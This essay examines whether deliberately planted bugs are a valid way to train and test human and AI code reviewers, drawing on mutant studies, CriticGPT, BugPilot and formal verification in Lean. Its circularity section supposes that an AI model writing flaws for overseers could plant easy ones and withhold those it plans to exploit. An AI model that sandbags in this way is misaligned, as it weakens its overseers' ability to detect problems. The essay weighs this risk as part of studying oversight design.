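Most of the evidence on whether seeded bugs resemble real ones concerns mutants, which are copies of a program with one small automatic change, such as a minus sign in place of a plus. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues collected 357 real faults developers had fixed in five Java programs, and generated 230,000 mutants of the same programs. For each real fault, they took the developers' existing tests and added the one that exposed the fault. If the new test also caught a mutant that the old tests had missed, they counted the fault as coupled to mutants.

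By this measure, 73% of the real faults were coupled to mutants, and better rules for making mutants could have covered roughly another 10%. The researchers could think of no suitable rule for the remaining 17%. More than half of those were wrong algorithms, which developers had to change or rewrite. In another of these faults, a program checked whether the product of two numbers was zero instead of checking each number. That mistake shows up only when the product is too big for the computer to store and comes out as zero.

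A wrong baseline in a summary is much like a mutant, because the organiser changes only one number. Leaving out failed training runs is more like a wrong algorithm, because no single altered word reveals it. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites two studies in which more than half of real faults involved more than two places in the code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) says that standard mutants may contain too many slips in arithmetic or logic and too few faulty algorithms.

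Coupling also applies more to automated tests than to people. A test that catches a swapped sign may also catch a wrong algorithm, because in both cases it runs the code and compares the output with the right answer. A person who spots a swapped sign by reading the code doesn't have that comparison to rely on.

Flaws that people plant by hand may instead be harder to detect than natural ones, which would make Mills's estimate too high. Andrews (2005) concluded that this seemed true of hand-seeded faults, but that mutants resembled real faults.

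In the comparison closest to AI oversight, *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether chip-design code met its specification. On the same 42 designs, the models missed natural bugs, all from AI-written code, in 28 of 504 judgements, but missed seeded bugs (mutants) in only 9 of 504. They wrongly rejected the correct versions about equally often in both cases. Each set of 504 judgements covers only 42 bugs, so a few unusually hard ones could account for much of the gap.

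A gap of this size barely affects Mills's estimate of the total number of bugs but badly distorts the estimate of how many remain. At these rates, reviewers would find 944 of 1,000 natural bugs. The formula would give a total of about 961, so the organiser would expect 17 undetected bugs when there were 56.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a far larger difference. They scored AI code reviewers with F1, a number from 0 to 1 that combines the share of flaws found with the share of objections that are right. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real code changes. But half of the planted changes were five lines or shorter, while half of the real ones were at least 117 lines. The answer key for the real changes was also generated automatically from whatever the developers had altered, including reformatting and other unrelated edits. The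 same model scored 0.364 on 50 other real changes with a key written by people, so much of the gap may come from the key.

People often can't tell AI-made bugs from real ones. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 programmers labelled bugs as real or synthetic and were right 55% of the time, and *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) found no evidence that experts could reliably tell the difference. This helps in an exercise because trainees are less likely to spot planted flaws by signs of editing, as some screeners may have done with misaligned weapons. But planted flaws that look real may still cover a narrower range than real flaws do. For example, all fifty flaws in a set could be wrong baselines.

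### Reviewers trained on planted bugs

*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) reports that software trained to detect bugs from planted examples often exceeds 90% accuracy on planted bugs, but fewer than 10% of its warnings are correct when it scans real programs. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between planted and real bugs, and proposes training detectors on planted bugs first and real ones afterwards.

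Rarity alone could produce a drop that large, though. If one piece of code in 100 has a bug, and a detector catches 90% of bugs but wrongly flags 10% of sound code, only about 8% of its warnings will be correct, even if the planted bugs were perfect copies of real ones.

OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), was an early attempt to train a language model as a reviewer in this way. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked critiques of the altered code, and the researchers trained a GPT-4 model to write critiques that would rank highly.

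The training carried over to natural bugs. On code with errors ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse on both planted and natural bugs. But compared with ordinary ChatGPT, one version of CriticGPT did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

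This is worse than what happened to the invented trainee C, who learned the practised patterns but got no worse at finding other flaws. A person could also get worse at finding other flaws if an exercise rewards only the objections in its answer key, because trainees would have a reason to stop mentioning anything the organiser had not planted.

The later paper *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) compared bugs that an AI agent planted on purpose with bugs it made by accident. The researchers told the agent either to break a program or to add a feature to it, and kept the cases in which an existing test then failed. They used successful repairs of these bugs to further train a model that could already fix about 49.9% of a standard set of 500 real bugs. Training on repairs of the deliberate bugs left that figure unchanged, while training on repairs of the accidental ones raised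 it to 51.9%.

The difference is small, and it did not appear in a smaller model, whose score went from 41.1% to 40.4% after the same training on accidental bugs. Fixing a reported bug is also a different skill from noticing one. The types of bug are more informative. Most of the deliberate bugs fell into two groups, both involving stored data that changes when it shouldn't, while the accidental ones were spread across types much like human bugs. But the researchers' prompt had suggested several bugs of those two types, which may partly explain the agent's lack of variety.

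Adding more planted bugs does not necessarily help. *RXSynth* (2026) describes experiments in which synthetic bugs chosen for their similarity to real ones worked better than a larger, unselected set. In those experiments, using all the synthetic examples could make results worse.

OpenAI has since moved to a more capable reviewer, which can run code and search a whole codebase. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it checks every proposed code change at the company, and that programmers change their code after about 53% of its comments. Its tests on known bugs include only issues that people had already confirmed, so they can't measure what else it overlooks. The same underlying model also writes much of the code it reviews, and it found known issues more consistently in human-written code than in its own.

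Brief searches up to December 2026 found no study that trained human reviewers on seeded bugs and then tested them on natural ones. Researchers instead use seeded bugs to measure how well people review code. For example, *First Come First Served* (2022) tested whether a file's position affected what people found. Participants reviewed five files without knowing that two of them contained planted bugs. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) lists other such experiments, including one in which 183 students reviewed code no better with a game-like tool than without it.

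The nearest workplace evidence comes from an analysis of almost 15 million mutants, which are small faults deliberately put into code to check whether its tests catch them. It found that developers who work with mutants write more tests and leave fewer mutants undetected. But the tool shows these developers which mutants their tests have missed, so the records don't show whether they got better at noticing bugs by themselves. A trial of that is still missing, and code review would be a good setting for it because companies keep dated records of natural bugs and their fixes.

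### The circularity objection

Using an AI system to write the flaws is cheap, but it may limit what trainees learn. They learn from the flaws they see, and an AI system can plant only flaws that it can generate and does not withhold. Practice on those flaws helps only partly with others, which may include the natural flaws that matter most. If all this is true, a good score in the exercise overstates how ready a trainee is.

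There is good evidence that what people learn depends on the flaws they see. The Berlin operators guarded against the kind of failure they had met in training, and CriticGPT overlooked errors that were rare in its training data. But trainees also learn from sound items and from the checks shown in a debriefing. People who had sorted only harmless objects still found weapons they had never seen. The objection is therefore weaker against an exercise that teaches what good evidence looks like.

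An AI author is limited by what it can conceive of only when it plants flaws deliberately. In Sonwane's experiment, the same agent produced a wider range of bugs by accident than it did on purpose. Models can also recognise many of their own mistakes. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave models 89 pieces of code they had written, each proved by a logic program to contain a security hole. When asked to look for such holes, the models recognised 70. The other 19 are the kind that an AI author would be least likely to plant. The models might have missed more without a hint about what to look for.

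Willingness is harder to assess. A model could deliberately keep its overseers weak by planting easy flaws and holding back the ones it planned to use. None of these bug-planting studies tested for this, and an organiser would struggle to detect it because withheld flaws leave no trace.

A well-meant choice of reward could also narrow the range of planted flaws. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), an AI author earns rewards for planting bugs that an AI solver learns to fix, and penalties for bugs that the solver almost always or almost never fixes. This is sensible for efficient practice, but it discourages the author from planting the flaws that the solver can't find. The researchers partly make up for this by turning the solver's failed repairs into new bugs, which nobody had to invent.

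The experiments on people support the claim that transfer is partial. Searchers and airport screeners kept only part of their gains when the targets changed.

Nobody can directly check whether the exercise leaves out the most important flaws, because nobody can list the flaws that everyone misses. There are some signs, though, that different models miss the same flaws. Kumar and colleagues tested five models, and four of them found none of the performance problems, such as a program that queries a database once for every item on a list instead of once for the whole list. In 19 of the 150 samples, no model found any of the bugs.

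The conclusion can be put in numbers. If a trainee catches a share a of flaws like those in the exercise and a share b of other flaws, and a share q of natural flaws are of the other kind, then the exercise overstates the trainee's hit rate at work by

q(a − b)

Trainee C catches 90% of the kinds of flaws practised in the exercise and 50% of others. If the exercise doesn't cover a fifth of natural flaws, C will catch 82% of flaws at work. If it doesn't cover half of them, C will catch 70%. Both figures are below the exercise score of 90% but well above the 50% that C caught before training. So the objection is mainly a reason to distrust the score, and a weaker reason to abandon the exercise.

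The problem is more serious if the flaws outside the exercise do more harm. Suppose they make up a fifth of natural flaws, but each does ten times as much damage as any other flaw. They then account for 71% of the damage. Despite that score of 90%, C would prevent only about 61% of the total, compared with 50% before training.

### Errors in the answer key

If an AI system decides which summaries are sound, the answer key will list the flawed summaries it misses as "sound". Suppose 20 of 100 summaries are flawed, and the system misses 21% of flaws, as the models in *Broken by Default* did. About four flawed summaries would pass along with the 80 sound ones, so roughly one "sound" item in 20 would be flawed.

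When the answer key marks a correct objection as a false alarm, the debriefing discourages the kind of objection the organisation most needs. This does more damage than leaving a type of flaw out of the exercise, which only deprives trainees of some practice.

Answer keys can be wrong even when they come from tests rather than an AI system's opinion. Mahmud started with 120 pairs of correct and buggy designs and found that six of the "buggy" ones worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. After removing them, Mahmud found one design on which all 12 models disagreed with the key, and the fault was a mismatch between the specification and the reference answer. Before the debriefing, an organiser could likewise recheck any item on which several good trainees disagree with the key.

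AI-written flaws also need checking for stray changes. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026) notes that a language model asked to add one fault may alter several things at once. A trainee could then find a real flaw that nobody had recorded.

### Flaws from other sources

People could write the flaws instead. They can think of some that AI systems overlook, as the performance problems show. But human authors have their own habits. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that their contractors' bugs were quite different from ChatGPT's natural errors, harder to find, and more severe. People may also not think of mistakes that no human would make.

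A model from a different company could also write the flaws. This helps only if the two models have different blind spots, but the models that all failed on the same 19 samples came from four companies. Kumar and colleagues also report that pooling two models' findings lowered the share of flaws found. That can't happen if a flaw counts as found whenever either model finds it, so the result is probably a mistake. In Mahmud's study, a majority vote of three models from different companies was about as accurate as the best single model. Both studies tested models as reviewers. A model might still plant flaws that another model would not, so directly comparing the flaws they write would be more useful.

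Organisers who use archives of real errors don't have to invent flaws, but the archives contain only errors that someone has noticed. McAleese and colleagues found that people spotted the natural bugs in their collection more easily than the planted ones, and point out that a person had already caught each natural bug once. Organisers can reduce this bias by preferring errors revealed by their consequences, such as a failed replication or a crash, over errors that a reader noticed.

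Exercise designers can also build an archive with Sonwane's method, by giving AI agents ordinary work and keeping the results that fail an independent check. These failures would come from current models, whereas older archives may be full of mistakes newer models no longer make. Sonwane and colleagues warn that the supply of such failures may shrink as models improve. The archive would also lack any flaws the check misses.

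The most complete answer to circularity is to use subjects in which something other than an AI system can establish the truth. For example, the company Axiom Math has AI agents rewrite published mathematics in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Mehta, in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, reports that the agents have done this for the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,654 pages, and produced about 16 million lines of checked code. According to QOSHE's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026), the company's software also found a gap in a well-known proof, an assumption that the economist Robert Aumann stated in 1976 but never proved.

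AI agents write the Lean code, but a small conventional program called the kernel checks each logical step. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel works quite differently from an AI model. The kernel has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them. Because the kernel checks only logic, an error can't get past it by sounding persuasive, as it might with an AI reviewer.

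An organiser could give trainees a published argument as it stood before a machine check exposed a gap, ask them to find the gap, and use the repaired version as the answer. Mathematicians also keep lists of errors that people have found. *Errata for The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, by Capdeboscq, Gorenstein and colleagues, thanks many individual readers and includes corrections as small as a wrong reference. Comparing the two sources would show how errors that readers caught differ from errors that survived until a machine check. Trainees who do well on the errors readers caught but badly on the others would have learned mainly to find what people already notice.

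The kernel can't check whether a formal statement matches what the original author meant. Rute (2025), on a discussion forum for Lean users, gives the example of writing "1/2 < 1" without saying what kind of numbers they are. Lean treats them as whole numbers and rounds 1/2 down to zero, so it correctly proves that zero is less than one. Rute also warns that a proof may rest on extra assumptions, each of which makes it much harder to trust.

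Such mismatches matter more for an exercise than for the final theorem. When Anthropic had its model Claude formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, people wrote only the one-line statement of the goal, and Claude agents wrote and checked one another's intermediate statements. A badly worded intermediate statement does no harm if the final proof still holds. But if an organiser uses it to decide whether a step in a published argument was sound, the answer key could be wrong, so a mathematician would have to compare each pair of statements used in the exercise.

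People may also disagree about whether a gap is a flaw. Scott Kominers, who had taught Aumann's theorem dozens of times at Harvard, asked his colleagues about an unproved assumption in the proof. According to QOSHE, they replied that the assumption made sense and that Aumann knew about it. A trainee who accepted that proof might have missed a real problem or sensibly ignored a technicality.

These errors were also made by humans, in mathematics. They would be good practice for people who will check AI-written proofs, though an AI system may make different mistakes. Most overseers will have to judge claims that no kernel can settle, such as whether two small experiments justify a general conclusion or whether a write-up should have mentioned the runs it left out. Skill at finding gaps in proofs might help with those judgements, but research on mental training gives little reason to expect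 it to transfer to such a different task.
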